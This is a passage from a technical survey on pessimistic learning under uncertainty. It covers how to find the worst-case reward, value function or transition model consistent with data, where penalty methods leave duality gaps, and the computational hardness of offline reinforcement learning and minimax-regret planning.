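For example, an action might have four recorded rewards that average 0.8, in a class that allows it any reward z from 0 to 1. Choosing z raises the error on the real data by 4(z − 0.8)², so with a tolerance of 0.36 the lowest acceptable reward is 0.5. An invented record of weight k adds (k/2)(z + 1)². For a precision of 0.01, the search starts with a weight of 36, which lowers the reward to 0. Weights of 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 also put the reward below 0.5, but 1.125 leaves it above 0.5. The search then approaches a weight of 1.6, where the reward is exactly 0.5.

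Foster and colleagues prove that the number of oracle calls for convex classes is of order log(1/α). Their stopping rule allows at most 17 halvings for a precision of 0.01, so the search takes at most 19 training runs.

The proof uses the smallest error that any function in the class can achieve while giving the action a reward of z. In a convex class, this error is a convex function of z. As the weight on the invented record increases, the selected reward therefore falls without skipping any value, and some weight puts it exactly at the edge of the version space.

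"Convex" here describes the functions, not the weights that produce them. A class is convex if the average of any two functions in it is also in it. The weights can be however complicated, because the oracle handles them. The one-weight reward model from earlier is not convex. The functions given by its two best-fitting weights, 1 and −1, average to a function with a gap of 1 between A and B and a gap of 0 between C and D, and no single weight produces both gaps.

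With preference data, the invented record is a comparison in which the target response loses to a reference response. The same reasoning applies because the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards and the invented comparison always becomes more likely as the target's reward falls relative to the reference's.

### From one response to a whole policy

A policy's value is an average over many responses, so the learner could find the lowest reward for each response separately and average the results. This gives a valid lower bound, but often a very loose one, because a single reward function may not give every response its lowest reward. If a policy spreads its answers evenly over 100 responses with independent uncertainties of equal size, the penalty is ten times too large by the ellipsoid formula.

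It is better to pull down the average itself, by looking for the reward that maximizes

L(r) − k [J(π; r) − J(μ; r)]

Here k is the strength of the pull. Gradient training can handle the extra term by sampling responses from the policy and the reference. An oracle that accepts only ordinary squared-error examples can closely approximate the term using one invented example per response. Each example has an extremely low target and a tiny weight, so it pulls with nearly constant force. If the class is convex, adjusting k then gives the policy's exact worst-case value.

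### Three rewards and a duality gap

Without convexity, the search can miss the worst reward even if every training run is perfect. The smallest example is a class of three rewards. A reward's excess loss is how far its log-likelihood falls below the maximum.

| Reward | Excess loss | Policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0 | 1.0 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0.6 |
| r₃ | 2 | 0 |

A slack of 1.5 rules out r₃, so the true worst value is 0.6. The penalty method instead picks the reward with the lowest total of

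value + λ × excess loss

for some penalty weight λ. This is the previous search with λ = 1/k, so a stronger pull means a smaller λ. For r₂ to beat r₁, 0.6 + λ must be at most 1, so λ must be at most 0.4. For r₂ to beat r₃, 0.6 + λ must be at most 2λ, so λ must be at least 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions. The method picks r₁ when λ is above 0.5 and r₃ when it is below, and never finds r₂.

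If the learner allows mixtures, it can choose r₃ with probability ¾ and r₁ with probability ¼. The average excess loss is 1.5, the most the slack allows, and the average value is 0.25. This is also the best bound the penalty method can give. At λ = 0.5 the lowest total is 1, and subtracting the largest permitted penalty, 0.5 × 1.5, leaves 0.25. The duality gap is therefore 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35.

The error is in the safe direction, since 0.25 is a valid lower bound on 0.6, but it can still lead to a bad choice. A second policy known to be worth 0.4 would look better than this one, even though this one is worth at least 0.6 under every reward in the version space.

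### Searching the class itself

*Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) gave a method that does not need convexity. To decide which labels to request, the learner computes the range of costs predicted by functions that fit the data well. It does this by adding an invented example to the data and changing the example's target as well as its weight.

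Their theorem applies to the class itself, not to mixtures of its members, but it does not guarantee that the slack is enforced exactly. The answer for the lowest prediction is no higher than the true minimum at the chosen slack, and at most √3 times the precision ε below the minimum at four times that slack. In the three-reward example, four times the slack is 6, which admits r₃. The method accepts r₃ and returns 0, which is even lower than the answer for mixtures.

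Foster and colleagues cite this method for nonconvex classes and say it needs on the order of 1/α oracle calls, but the theorem gives a count of order ε⁻² log(1/ε). For a precision of 0.01, ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 100 calls and the second about 46,000.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) replaced the method in the journal version of the paper because its loose version space made the learner request too many labels. The new algorithm assumes a convex class and searches over probability distributions on its members. This doesn't change the answer for a convex class, but for a nonconvex class the answer would apply to mixtures of members rather than single members. To find the lowest prediction, the algorithm minimizes the average squared prediction and takes the square root. In the three-reward example, the permitted mixture with the lowest average squared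 prediction is half r₂ and half r₃. That average is 0.18, so the answer would be about 0.42 instead of 0.6.

A simple scan does handle a single response with on the order of 1/α retrainings, and it changes the slack much less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner tries targets t = 0, α, 2α and so on up to 1 for the invented example, retraining once for each. The invented example adds (ζ/α²)(v − t)² to the loss, where ζ is the slack and v is the response's reward. The learner stops at the first target where the reward that the oracle returns has an excess loss of at most 1.25ζ. This happens no later than the target closest to the true worst value, because there the true worst reward's excess loss plus the added term is at most 1.25ζ, and the oracle minimizes that sum. The value the learner finds is less than 2α above the true worst case, and no lower than the worst case at a slack of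 1.25ζ.

In the example, 1.25 times the slack is 1.875, which still excludes r₃, and a scan in steps of 0.1 returns 0.6. The duality gap therefore comes from using a penalty with constant slope. Strongly penalizing distance from a chosen value can select rewards that a constant-slope penalty misses.

This doesn't extend easily to policies. The squared distance between a policy's average reward and a target is not a sum of separate terms for each response, so it can't be encoded as ordinary training examples. A learner that can only add ordinary examples is limited to the constant pull, which brings back the gap.

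### Do large networks close the gap?

The gap would disappear if the class were convex, meaning that it also contained all weighted averages of its members. In the example, the reward function ¼r₁ + ¾r₃ has an excess loss of at most 1.5, because the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, and the policy's value under it is 0.25. If the class contained this function, the true worst value would be at most 0.25. A network with twice as many hidden units can represent the average of two networks exactly, so a class of very large networks may be close to convex.

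Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, develop this idea for training under constraints in general. They compare the penalty method, with its weight set to give the best bound, with the constrained problem over a rich space of functions that no single architecture needs to cover. The error depends on how well the networks approximate that space and on how hard the constraint is to satisfy. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* gives an explicit version. That paper (2020) bounds the error by

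(1 + Λ) M ε + (a sampling error of order √(log N / N))

Here ε measures how closely the networks can approximate the functions in the rich space, M bounds how fast the losses change with the network's output, and Λ is the penalty weight on the average loss. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to non-convex losses. The inner minimization doesn't need this extension, since its loss is convex in the rewards and its objective is linear.

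A fine-tuned reward model meets some of the conditions. The theory requires bounded losses, which holds if the rewards are bounded. Duality arguments also need some reward that strictly satisfies the constraint, and the maximum-likelihood reward always does. Ordinary training provides a network that satisfies the constraints, which Chamon and Ribeiro stress can be difficult to find. Bounding the sampling error requires a class simple enough to learn from the available data, which is doubtful for a billion weights and 100,000 comparisons. This requirement matters less here because the recorded comparisons themselves define the version space.

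The approximation condition is harder to judge. The set of all networks with a given large architecture may be nearly convex. But fine-tuning starts from one set of pretrained weights, and Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest that it reaches only some of the networks that fit well. Nobody appears to have measured ε for the networks that fine-tuning can reach.

Even a small ε may not be enough, because Λ is large when the constraint is tight. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, the slack is 100, and the worst case is 1 below the estimated value, a penalty of 1. In the ellipsoid formula, the penalty grows with the square root of the slack, so one more unit of slack lowers the worst case by about 0.005. The bound constrains the average loss, and one unit of average loss is 100,000 units of total loss, so Λ is about 500. With M equal to 1, an ε of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.5,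 which is half the penalty.

As described earlier, richness also has a drawback, because the worst case is uninformative if the networks can represent almost anything. Kernel classes with a norm limit are both convex and restricted. The theory would help with neural reward models only if someone found a restriction that keeps the class nearly convex and the worst case informative.

Convexity also affects whether the penalty method converges. Chamon and colleagues adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it when the network violates the constraint and lowering it when the network satisfies the constraint with slack. In the three-reward example, this would switch between r₁ and r₃ forever. Only the average over many steps approaches 0.25, and neither r₁ nor r₃ is the true worst reward.

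### When training is not an oracle

Training a reward model on real comparisons usually works, but the oracle must also find the best fit when the data include invented examples that contradict what the model has learned. In the class built from a logical formula, fitting the real comparisons of A with B was trivial. Adding an invented comparison in which C loses to B would make the oracle search for an assignment that satisfies the formula, so the oracle itself would have to solve the hard problem.

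In the one-weight model, this failure can go unnoticed. A perfect oracle finds the true worst case, −1.1. Even the slightest pull makes the negative weights the best overall fit, and a pull of about 44 leads to −1.1, the edge of the version space. Gradient descent started from the fitted weight of 1 instead stops at 0.9, another edge of the version space, at a pull of about 35. Pushing the weight over the hill at zero would take a pull of about 85. A binary search that restarts every run from 1 therefore settles on 0.9 and returns a worst case that is 2 units too high.

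The safety of the penalty method depends on the same assumption. If a perfect oracle returns a reward just outside the version space, no reward inside gives the policy a lower value. If one did, it would also fit the data better, so the oracle would have returned it instead. This argument fails if training stops at a local minimum, and the learner then has no guarantee that the value it computed is a lower bound.

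The number of training runs is also an obstacle. If a policy changes 1,000 times during training and each version needs 19 runs, the learner must train 19,000 reward models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe methods that retrain repeatedly on the whole data set as too demanding for larger problems. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, add that such methods keep all the data in memory and add to it before each training run. Their own algorithm avoids version spaces, but it relies on trying actions and observing the results, which a learner with a fixed set of comparisons cannot do.

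The experiments in these papers therefore use shortcuts. For boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many decision trees, Foster and colleagues fit the trees once per stage and then adjusted only the predictions at their leaves. With the trees fixed, the predictions are linear in the leaf values, so the search is over a convex class and has a closed-form solution. The method did well across 18 data sets, but with boosted trees it sometimes did worse than bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data. Foster and colleagues suggest that fixing the trees may be partly responsible.

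Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimated how far a single training update would move a prediction, and used this to calculate the weight without retraining. One step of their approximation overstates how much the fit worsens, so their ranges are narrower than the exact ones. That was acceptable for choosing which labels to request, but it is a problem for a cautious learner, because a range that is too narrow makes the worst case look better than it is.

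### Fixing the penalty in advance

An engineer can avoid searching over weights by fixing one λ in advance for every policy. Jiang and Xie point out that a fixed penalty defines a different algorithm, which needs its own analysis. Chamon and Ribeiro note that suitable penalty weights often depend on the problem, and that guarantees for the penalized objective do not show whether the solution satisfies the original constraint.

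With linear rewards, the ellipsoid constraint subtracts βs from a policy's estimated value, where s = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) is the uncertainty about that value. If the learner replaces this constraint with the penalty (λ/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) for moving away from the best fit, minimizing over θ subtracts s²/(2λ) instead. Doubling the uncertainty then quadruples the amount subtracted rather than doubling it. In the earlier example with two features, Q was 12 times as uncertain as P, so for a fixed λ the amount subtracted is 144 times as large for Q as for P.

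No choice of λ makes the penalty agree with the constraint in general. Consider three responses with estimated values of 0, 0.4 and 0.9 and uncertainties of 0, 1 and 2. Under the constraint, the middle response beats the first only if β is below 0.4 and beats the third only if β is above 0.5, so the learner never chooses it. A fixed penalty of 0.3s² gives the three responses scores of 0, 0.1 and −0.3, so the learner chooses the middle one. That choice may be sensible, but Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for the version space does not automatically apply to it.

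## How did the same obstacle appear in offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past decisions, without running the policy during training. It suits areas such as medicine and education, where experiments can harm people. Each entry in the record lists the state s, the action a, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. Numerical rewards are more informative than comparisons, but an action can also affect rewards many steps later. A value function f(s, a) estimates the reward for taking a in s plus all later rewards if the policy π makes every later decision. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

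In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded data cover only some actions, so many value functions can fit them. Researchers were already looking for the worst of these functions two years before Zhan and colleagues posed the problem for preferences.

### A version space for each policy

The true value function of a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation:

f(s, a) = average of [ r + γ f(s′, π) ]

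Here f(s′, π) is the average of f over the actions that π would take in s′, and the outer average is over the rewards and next states that can follow a. The Bellman error of a candidate f is the difference between the two sides. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep every value function in a class F whose average squared Bellman error, as estimated from the record, is at most a slack ε. They score the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it at the starting state s₀, and choose the policy with the highest score:

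max over π of min over f in V(π) of f(s₀, π)

Recorded rewards fix the absolute level of the values, so there is no reference term. The guarantee is similar to FREEHAND's. Under suitable assumptions about F, the chosen policy falls short of any well-covered policy by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

### Why random transitions bias the error

The obvious estimate of the squared Bellman error is the average of (f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))² over the recorded transitions. This estimate is wrong when the next state is random, even with unlimited data.

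Suppose each episode starts in the same state and moves to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. Without discounting, the true values of the starting, good and bad states are 0.5, 1 and 0. The true value function has a squared error of 0.25 per episode, because the next state is always worth 0.5 more or less than the starting state. Changing the values of the good and bad states to 0.75 and 0.25 reduces the error to 0.125, half from each step. The obvious estimate therefore ranks the wrong function above the true one.

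In ordinary regression, noise in the labels adds the same amount to every candidate's error, so it doesn't change which candidate is best. Here the label r + γ f(s′, π) contains the candidate, so the noise is smaller for candidates that assign similar values to different next states. Jiang and Xie recount Baird's 1995 remedy of drawing two independent next states for the same state and action. A simulator can supply the second draw but a historical record cannot, a difficulty researchers call the double-sampling problem.

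Xie and colleagues instead use an older method that estimates the noise and subtracts it. Let L(g, f, π) be the average of (g(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))², the error of a function g that tries to predict f's labels. The corrected estimate is

E(f, π) = L(f, f, π) − min over g in F of L(g, f, π)

If F is rich enough, the best g predicts the average label, so its only remaining error is the noise. In the example, subtracting this error leaves the true function with 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the wrong function with 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.

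The correction is unnecessary if each action has only one possible reward and next state. It also makes no difference when γ is zero, because the labels then don't contain f and the subtracted term is the same for every candidate. In that case, the version space is the squared-error set that Foster and colleagues searched by retraining. The extra difficulty therefore arises because the label includes a prediction of an uncertain future.

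### A search inside the constraint

A computer can check whether a reward belongs to the version space in one pass over the comparisons, because the maximum-likelihood reward provides a fixed benchmark. Checking a value function requires a new regression, because the benchmark is the best predictor of that function's own labels. The constraint is equivalent to

L(f, f, π) − L(g, f, π) ≤ ε for every g in F

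so the minimization over f now contains a maximization over g. With neural networks, this means training two networks with opposing objectives. Poor training of the second network makes the Bellman error look too small, so the set keeps functions that it should exclude and the bound is lower than necessary. Poor training of the first network has the more dangerous effect described earlier, a value that is too high to be a lower bound.

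The set also depends on the policy, because the labels contain f(s′, π). A learner with a list of 1,000 rewards needs 1,000 passes over the comparisons to find the version space, and can then use it for every policy. But with 1,000 value functions and 1,000 policies, the direct method takes a billion passes, because it computes L for every combination of f, g and π.

A convex class no longer guarantees an easy search either. For a fixed g, the left side of the constraint contains the product −2γ f(s, a) f(s′, π), which is not convex in f. Suppose f(s, a) = w and f(s′, π) = 2w for some w between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and all rewards zero. The record contains only the step from s to s′. The true value function has w = 0.

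The label for f(s, a) is 1.8w, so the uncorrected squared error is 0.64w². At w = 1 the label is 1.8, but no function in the class can predict more than 1 at (s, a), so f itself is the best predictor and the corrected error is zero. With a slack of 0.05, the version space is two separate intervals, from 0 to about 0.28 and from about 0.97 to 1. A search that starts at 1 stops at 0.97, although the true worst case is 0. A learner who knew that this example has no randomness could skip the correction and avoid the problem.

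The theory excludes such cases by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that for every f in the class, the class also contains the best predictor of f's labels. Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging the class can make this assumption fail, because each added function creates new labels that the class must be able to predict. Using a larger network, the usual remedy for a poor fit, may therefore make things worse.

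### Leaving the search to a subroutine

Xie and colleagues also propose a more practical algorithm, Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI), which assumes a subroutine for the inner minimization:

1. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Use the subroutine to find the value function f that minimizes f(s₀, π) + λE(f, π) for the current policy π.
3. In every state, multiply the probability of each action a by exp(η f(s, a)), where η is a small step size, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.
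4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
5. Return a mixture of the T policies, which picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

With η = 0.1, if an action's value under f is one point higher than another's, its odds relative to that action rise by about 10 per cent each round. This step takes little computation when there are few actions. The computer stores the earlier value functions and calculates a state's probabilities only as needed.

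Step 2 replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty, so PSPI needs its own analysis, as discussed in the previous section. Its guarantee is also weaker than the original method's. The bound on the shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the original method. Xie and colleagues note that their proof counts the possible policies conservatively. For linear value functions, the rate improves to n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

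### Linear value functions

Suppose f(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) for known features φ. The minimization over g is then an ordinary linear regression, which has a formula. Xie and colleagues substitute this formula into E and find that the result is quadratic in θ. If the matrices involved are invertible, we can write it as

E(θ, π) = (θ − θ̂)ᵀ AᵀΣA (θ − θ̂), where A = I − γΣ⁻¹B

Σ is the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ over the record, and B is the average of φ(s, a)φ(s′, π)ᵀ. The centre θ̂ is the standard LSTDQ estimate. A matrix of the form AᵀΣA is positive semidefinite, so E is convex and the subroutine only has to solve a convex quadratic program. Xie and colleagues show that the problem stays convex without invertibility.

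This works because g can be any linear function, however large. In the example with w, removing the limit on g would make the corrected error 0.64w², which is convex. Jiang and Xie note that limits on θ only add convex constraints.

The version space is now an ellipsoid, so the formula for linear rewards applies here too:

lowest value = θ̂ · φ₀ − √ε √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u = (Aᵀ)⁻¹φ₀

Here φ₀ is the policy's average feature vector at the starting state. The vector u estimates the discounted sum of features encountered under the policy from that state onward, and it replaces the policy's average features in the reward formula.

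Because u sums over the future, small errors at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose there is only one state and one action, the reward is always 0.3, and γ is 0.9. The true value is 3, and the Bellman error of a candidate value v is 0.1v − 0.3. A slack of 0.0025 allows a Bellman error of 0.05 in either direction, so v can be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, which is an error of up to 0.5 in the total.

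For neural networks, the subroutine has no such formula. Jiang and Xie write that its "general feasibility is unclear". They cite some successes in training deep networks on similar min-max problems, but say the method is hard to tune. Like the remarks about preference rewards, their assessment is about known methods and doesn't prove that the search is hard.

### A neural implementation

The algorithm ATAC, from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies a similar idea to neural networks. It trains a policy network, the actor, against a value network, the critic. The critic minimizes

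average of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + βE(f, π)

where the average is over the recorded states and actions. The first term is the advantage, according to f, of the policy's actions over the recorded ones, so the recorded behaviour serves as the reference. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes β as the balance between pessimism and Bellman consistency. If β is zero, the critic can give a low value to any departure from the recorded actions, and the safest policy is to copy them. A large β keeps the critic close to functions that fit the record.

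In theory, the critic fully minimizes its objective for each policy before the actor changes. The paper proves that, for a wide range of β, the resulting policy outperforms the one that produced the data. The implementation instead updates both networks by gradient steps, with the critic learning faster. It also replaces the corrected Bellman error with a surrogate that combines two older heuristics to make training more stable.

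ATAC consistently outperformed the leading methods of its time on several continuous-control problems in D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. This is good evidence that the approach produces useful policies. But benchmark scores measure the policy, so they don't show how close the critic came to the worst value function.

Jiang and Xie explain that the implementation loses the theoretical guarantee because it relies on temporal-difference updates. These updates move f(s, a) towards r + γ f(s′, π), which they treat as a fixed number. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, this amounts to fitting the last step first, freezing the result, and then fitting the step before it. Pessimism about the starting state then has little influence on the values of later states.

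For example, suppose an episode has two steps and no discounting. The data contain 100 examples of the first step, all with zero reward and the same next state, and four examples of the second step, with an average reward of 0.8. The total squared error may exceed its minimum by up to 0.36. A search that adjusts the values of both steps together can lower the starting value to 0.49. A method that first fits the second step and freezes its value at 0.8 can lower the starting value only to 0.74, because it ignores the uncertainty in the second step, where most of the uncertainty lies. ATAC's critic also applies pessimism at later recorded states, so the effect may be milder for ATAC, but the proof doesn't cover the updates ATAC uses.

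### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Jin, Yang and Wang avoid the search over value functions with Pessimistic Value Iteration (PEVI), the method behind the kernel penalty described earlier. PEVI works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a regression to the reward plus the best pessimistic value at the next state, subtracts a penalty b(s, a) for uncertainty, and uses the result in the labels for the step before. PEVI fixes the labels before each regression, so double sampling is not a problem. Temporal-difference updates are also harmless, because every step has its own penalty.

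The disadvantage is that uncertainties in different states can't cancel, so the total penalty can be much too large, as it can when each response has its own worst case. Xie and colleagues limit this problem by applying pessimism only to the value at the starting state. In theory, their original method needs less data than PEVI for linear problems with few actions, by a factor of about the number of features.

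PEVI also needs a stronger assumption about the class. Subtracting the penalty can take a function outside the class, so proofs usually assume that for every function, including those outside the class, the class contains the best predictor of the labels that function produces. Jiang and Xie show that for linear classes, this assumption requires the transition probabilities to be linear in the features.

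With neural networks, each regression is routine, but nobody has a reliable formula for b. Engineers often compute b from last-layer features, but the result can be overconfident for the reasons given earlier. PEVI therefore avoids searching for a worst function but requires estimating a network's uncertainty at every state and action.

### Planning in the worst environment

Another approach keeps a set of transition models, which give the probability of each next state, and evaluates the policy in the worst of them. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) develops this approach as Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO). In the version Jiang and Xie describe, the set contains every model whose log-likelihood on the recorded transitions is close enough to the maximum. FREEHAND later used the same kind of set for rewards.

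This constraint is much simpler than the one on Bellman errors. A computer can check a model in one pass over the record, the set is the same for every policy, and the method does not need Bellman completeness. However, the model class must contain the true transition model, which is usually a stronger assumption than containing the true value function.

The objective is harder because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose a policy earns 1 if it passes two gates. In every model, the chance of passing the first gate is p and the chance of passing the second is 1 − p, and the data show only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7. This set of models is convex. The policy's value, p(1 − p), is 0.16 at p = 0.2, 0.21 at p = 0.7, and higher in between. A search that starts at p = 0.6 and lowers the value step by step ends at p = 0.7 and returns 0.21, missing the worst case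 of 0.16. The 2016 NP-hardness proof mentioned earlier concerns this kind of search, for the environment in which a policy does worst relative to a baseline.

The search is easy when there are few states and the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. An algorithm can then work backwards and choose the worst transition at each state separately. Research on robust Markov decision processes, which takes the set of possible environments as given, has long used this method. In the gates example, the method would combine a 0.2 chance at the first gate with a 0.3 chance at the second, for a value of 0.06. This is a valid lower bound, but it is well below 0.16 because no single model in the class has both probabilities.

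Jiang and Xie also consider adapting PSPI to a given set of environments, with a perfect subroutine for finding the worst one. They find that PSPI's guarantee carries over directly only if the environments have the same transitions and differ only in their rewards. Text generation with an unknown reward meets this condition.

### Which subroutines are enough?

In *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the subroutines that reinforcement learning algorithms assume are available. They measure each subroutine by how many ordinary regressions it requires and how accurate those regressions must be. They study low-rank environments, where each transition probability is the inner product of two lists of d unknown features, one for the current state and action and one for the next state.

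Evaluating a fixed policy in a given model takes the least computation, since it is a convex regression problem. Finding the best policy takes one regression for each of the H steps, but the bound requires extreme accuracy. With four actions, ten steps and the most favourable data coverage, the permitted error shrinks by a factor of about 10¹². Optimizing over every model that fits the data takes the most computation. The best known method tries a grid of models, which multiplies the number of regressions by roughly 2 to the power d² for d features, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For ten features, that factor is about 10³⁰.

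This last task is to find the most favourable model, whereas CPPO searches for the least favourable. Huang and colleagues stress that their figures are upper bounds and that a faster method may exist. Their own algorithm avoids the task by fitting one model and adding a bonus for poorly covered features, which is much like PEVI's penalty with the opposite sign. It needs only regressions and samples that cover the relevant states.

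*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) mainly studies environments in which a small number of hidden states produce rich observations, such as camera images, and each observation determines its hidden state. Under a mild condition, a regression subroutine that predicts from pairs of observations is both necessary and sufficient for exploring these environments. If the learner can return to earlier observations, regression on single observations is enough. For low-rank environments, the paper gives cryptographic evidence that the equivalent of single-observation regression is not enough, even with this ability.

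Both papers study learners that explore, so they don't settle whether regression is enough to find the worst value function for a fixed dataset. But Rohatgi and Foster also distinguish finding the best predictor within a given class, which is NP-hard for many classes, from finding an accurate predictor of any form, which researchers think is unlikely to be NP-hard. A cautious learner ultimately needs a policy, not a member of the reward class, so finding a good cautious policy may not be hard even if finding the worst reward is.

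In *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) similarly require less than the exact worst value function. They need a function f that overestimates the current policy's value by at most a small amount. It must also not fall far below its own Bellman labels, on average over the states and actions of the policy the learner wants to match. The true value function has both properties, so a method could provide the guarantee without finding the lowest function in the version space. The learner can't directly check the second property, because it depends on what an unknown policy would encounter. Li and colleagues assume a subroutine that returns such a function and focus on how to update the policy.

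The table compares the inner minimization for the three kinds of unknown.

| | Preference rewards | Value functions | Transition models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Log-likelihood of the comparisons is near its maximum | Estimated Bellman error is small; checking it takes a regression | Log-likelihood of the transitions is near its maximum |
| Objective | Average reward relative to a reference, linear in the reward | Predicted value at the start, linear in the value function | Value of the policy in the model, not linear in the transition probabilities |
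| Set depends on the policy | No | Yes | No |
| Known tractable cases | Short lists, linear rewards, kernels with a norm limit | Short lists, linear functions | Short lists, few states with independent uncertainty |

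## Does choosing the policy add hardness of its own?

In a small problem where only the reward is uncertain, a learner that can find the worst reward for any policy can also find the best policy efficiently. Several similar problems are NP-hard, including ones with an uncertain environment or an optimistic learner. With language models, choosing the policy also requires searching an enormous number of possible responses, which can be hard even when the reward is known.

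### A linear program for small problems

Suppose a decision process has a few hundred states, and the learner knows how each action changes the state. A policy's visit frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A table of nonnegative numbers describes some policy exactly when it satisfies, for every state s′,

Σₐ f(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

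Here start(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P gives the transition probabilities. Dividing each f(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy.

The policy's value under a reward r is r · f, which is linear in f. For a list of candidate rewards r₁, …, rₘ and a reference with frequencies f_μ, the max-min problem is therefore a linear program:

maximize z, subject to z ≤ rⱼ · (f − f_μ) for every j and the constraints on f

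McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, used a program of this kind to plan a robot's path past hidden sensors. The cost of each location depends on where the sensors are. The method would also suit a robot scored by three judges on speed, power consumption and precision, if only the lowest score counts. For one known reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the best policy against several rewards may have to be random. In their laser-tag example, the robot chooses at random among several paths.

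For linear rewards, the convex version space replaces the list. The value is then convex in the reward for a fixed policy and concave in the policy for a fixed reward. Standard methods solve such convex-concave problems to any desired precision in polynomial time.

The outer maximization stays easy even if the version space is not convex. For each reward, the value is linear in f, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The worst-case value is therefore concave in f even when the version space has a billion separate pieces, as in the 30-weight model. The worst reward also gives the slope of this function at the current policy, so the ellipsoid method can find a nearly optimal policy with a polynomial number of calls to the inner solver.

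A simpler method keeps a list of rewards. It finds the best policy against the list, asks the inner solver for that policy's worst reward, and adds this reward to the list. It stops when the new reward does not lower the policy's value. In the three-response example with an even mixture of A and B as the reference, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Reward added (A, C) | Best policy against the list | Value against the list | True worst case |
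|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85, 1.5 (the fitted reward) | Always C | 1.08 | −2.65 |
| 2 | 1.30, −2 | A 94%, C 6% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.42, −2 | Always A | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The value computed against the list is too high until the list contains the rewards that determine the worst case. McMahan and colleagues found that related methods were at least ten times faster on their path-planning problem than solving the full linear program directly.

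This argument relies on a known environment, a fixed reference, a learner that minimizes over rewards, and a version space that is the same for every policy. Changing any one of these conditions can make the problem NP-hard. Other difficulties arise when the policy is a neural network or when there are too many possible responses to list.

### Uncertain environments

If the environment is uncertain, choosing a policy can be NP-hard even when finding a given policy's worst case is trivial. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves this by turning a 3-SAT formula into a set of possible environments, one for each clause. In each, the learner sets the variables to true or false in turn and earns a reward of 1 if a choice satisfies that environment's clause.

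With 20 clauses, finding a policy's worst case only requires computing its value in 20 environments. But a policy that earns 1 in all of them gives a satisfying assignment, so finding the best policy solves 3-SAT. The paper states its theorem for regret, which is how far a policy's value falls below that of the best policy in each environment. Without discounting, the best value is 1 in every environment, so the construction also works for worst-case value.

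The linear program fails here because the same policy has different visit frequencies in different environments. Text generation avoids this difficulty, as it does in the search for the worst environment.

### Comparing with the best policy for each reward

A learner can also minimize its worst-case regret over uncertain rewards. The regret of a policy with frequencies f under a reward r is

max over g of (r · g − r · f)

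where g ranges over the frequencies of all policies. Unlike the max-min objective, regret has no fixed reference, because the best comparison policy changes with the reward.

The two rules can choose very different policies. In the three-response example, always answering A has a worst-case regret of 1.58, which occurs when A is worth 0.42 and C is worth 2. Answering C about 32 per cent of the time and A otherwise lowers this to about 1.07. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because max-min policies tend to be conservative.

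Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is NP-hard, but they also gave efficient algorithms for favourable cases. The difficulty is that the adversary chooses both r and g, and the objective contains their product. Regan and Boutilier note that writing the search in terms of frequencies gives a nonconvex quadratic program. They instead solve a program with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, indicating whether the comparison policy takes that action in that state.

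Their algorithm also builds up a list of bad rewards, and in practice it needs few rounds. Choosing the policy is fast, and each round is slow only because of the adversary's search. Minimax regret is therefore hard because of its inner problem. This hardness doesn't carry over to the max-min objective, where the adversary chooses only the reward.

The adversary's search is easy with three responses because it only has to consider three comparison policies, but with 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic policies. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier reduce the number of policies to search by considering only those that are optimal for some possible reward. But they report in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that there are generally too many of these policies for the method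 to help much.

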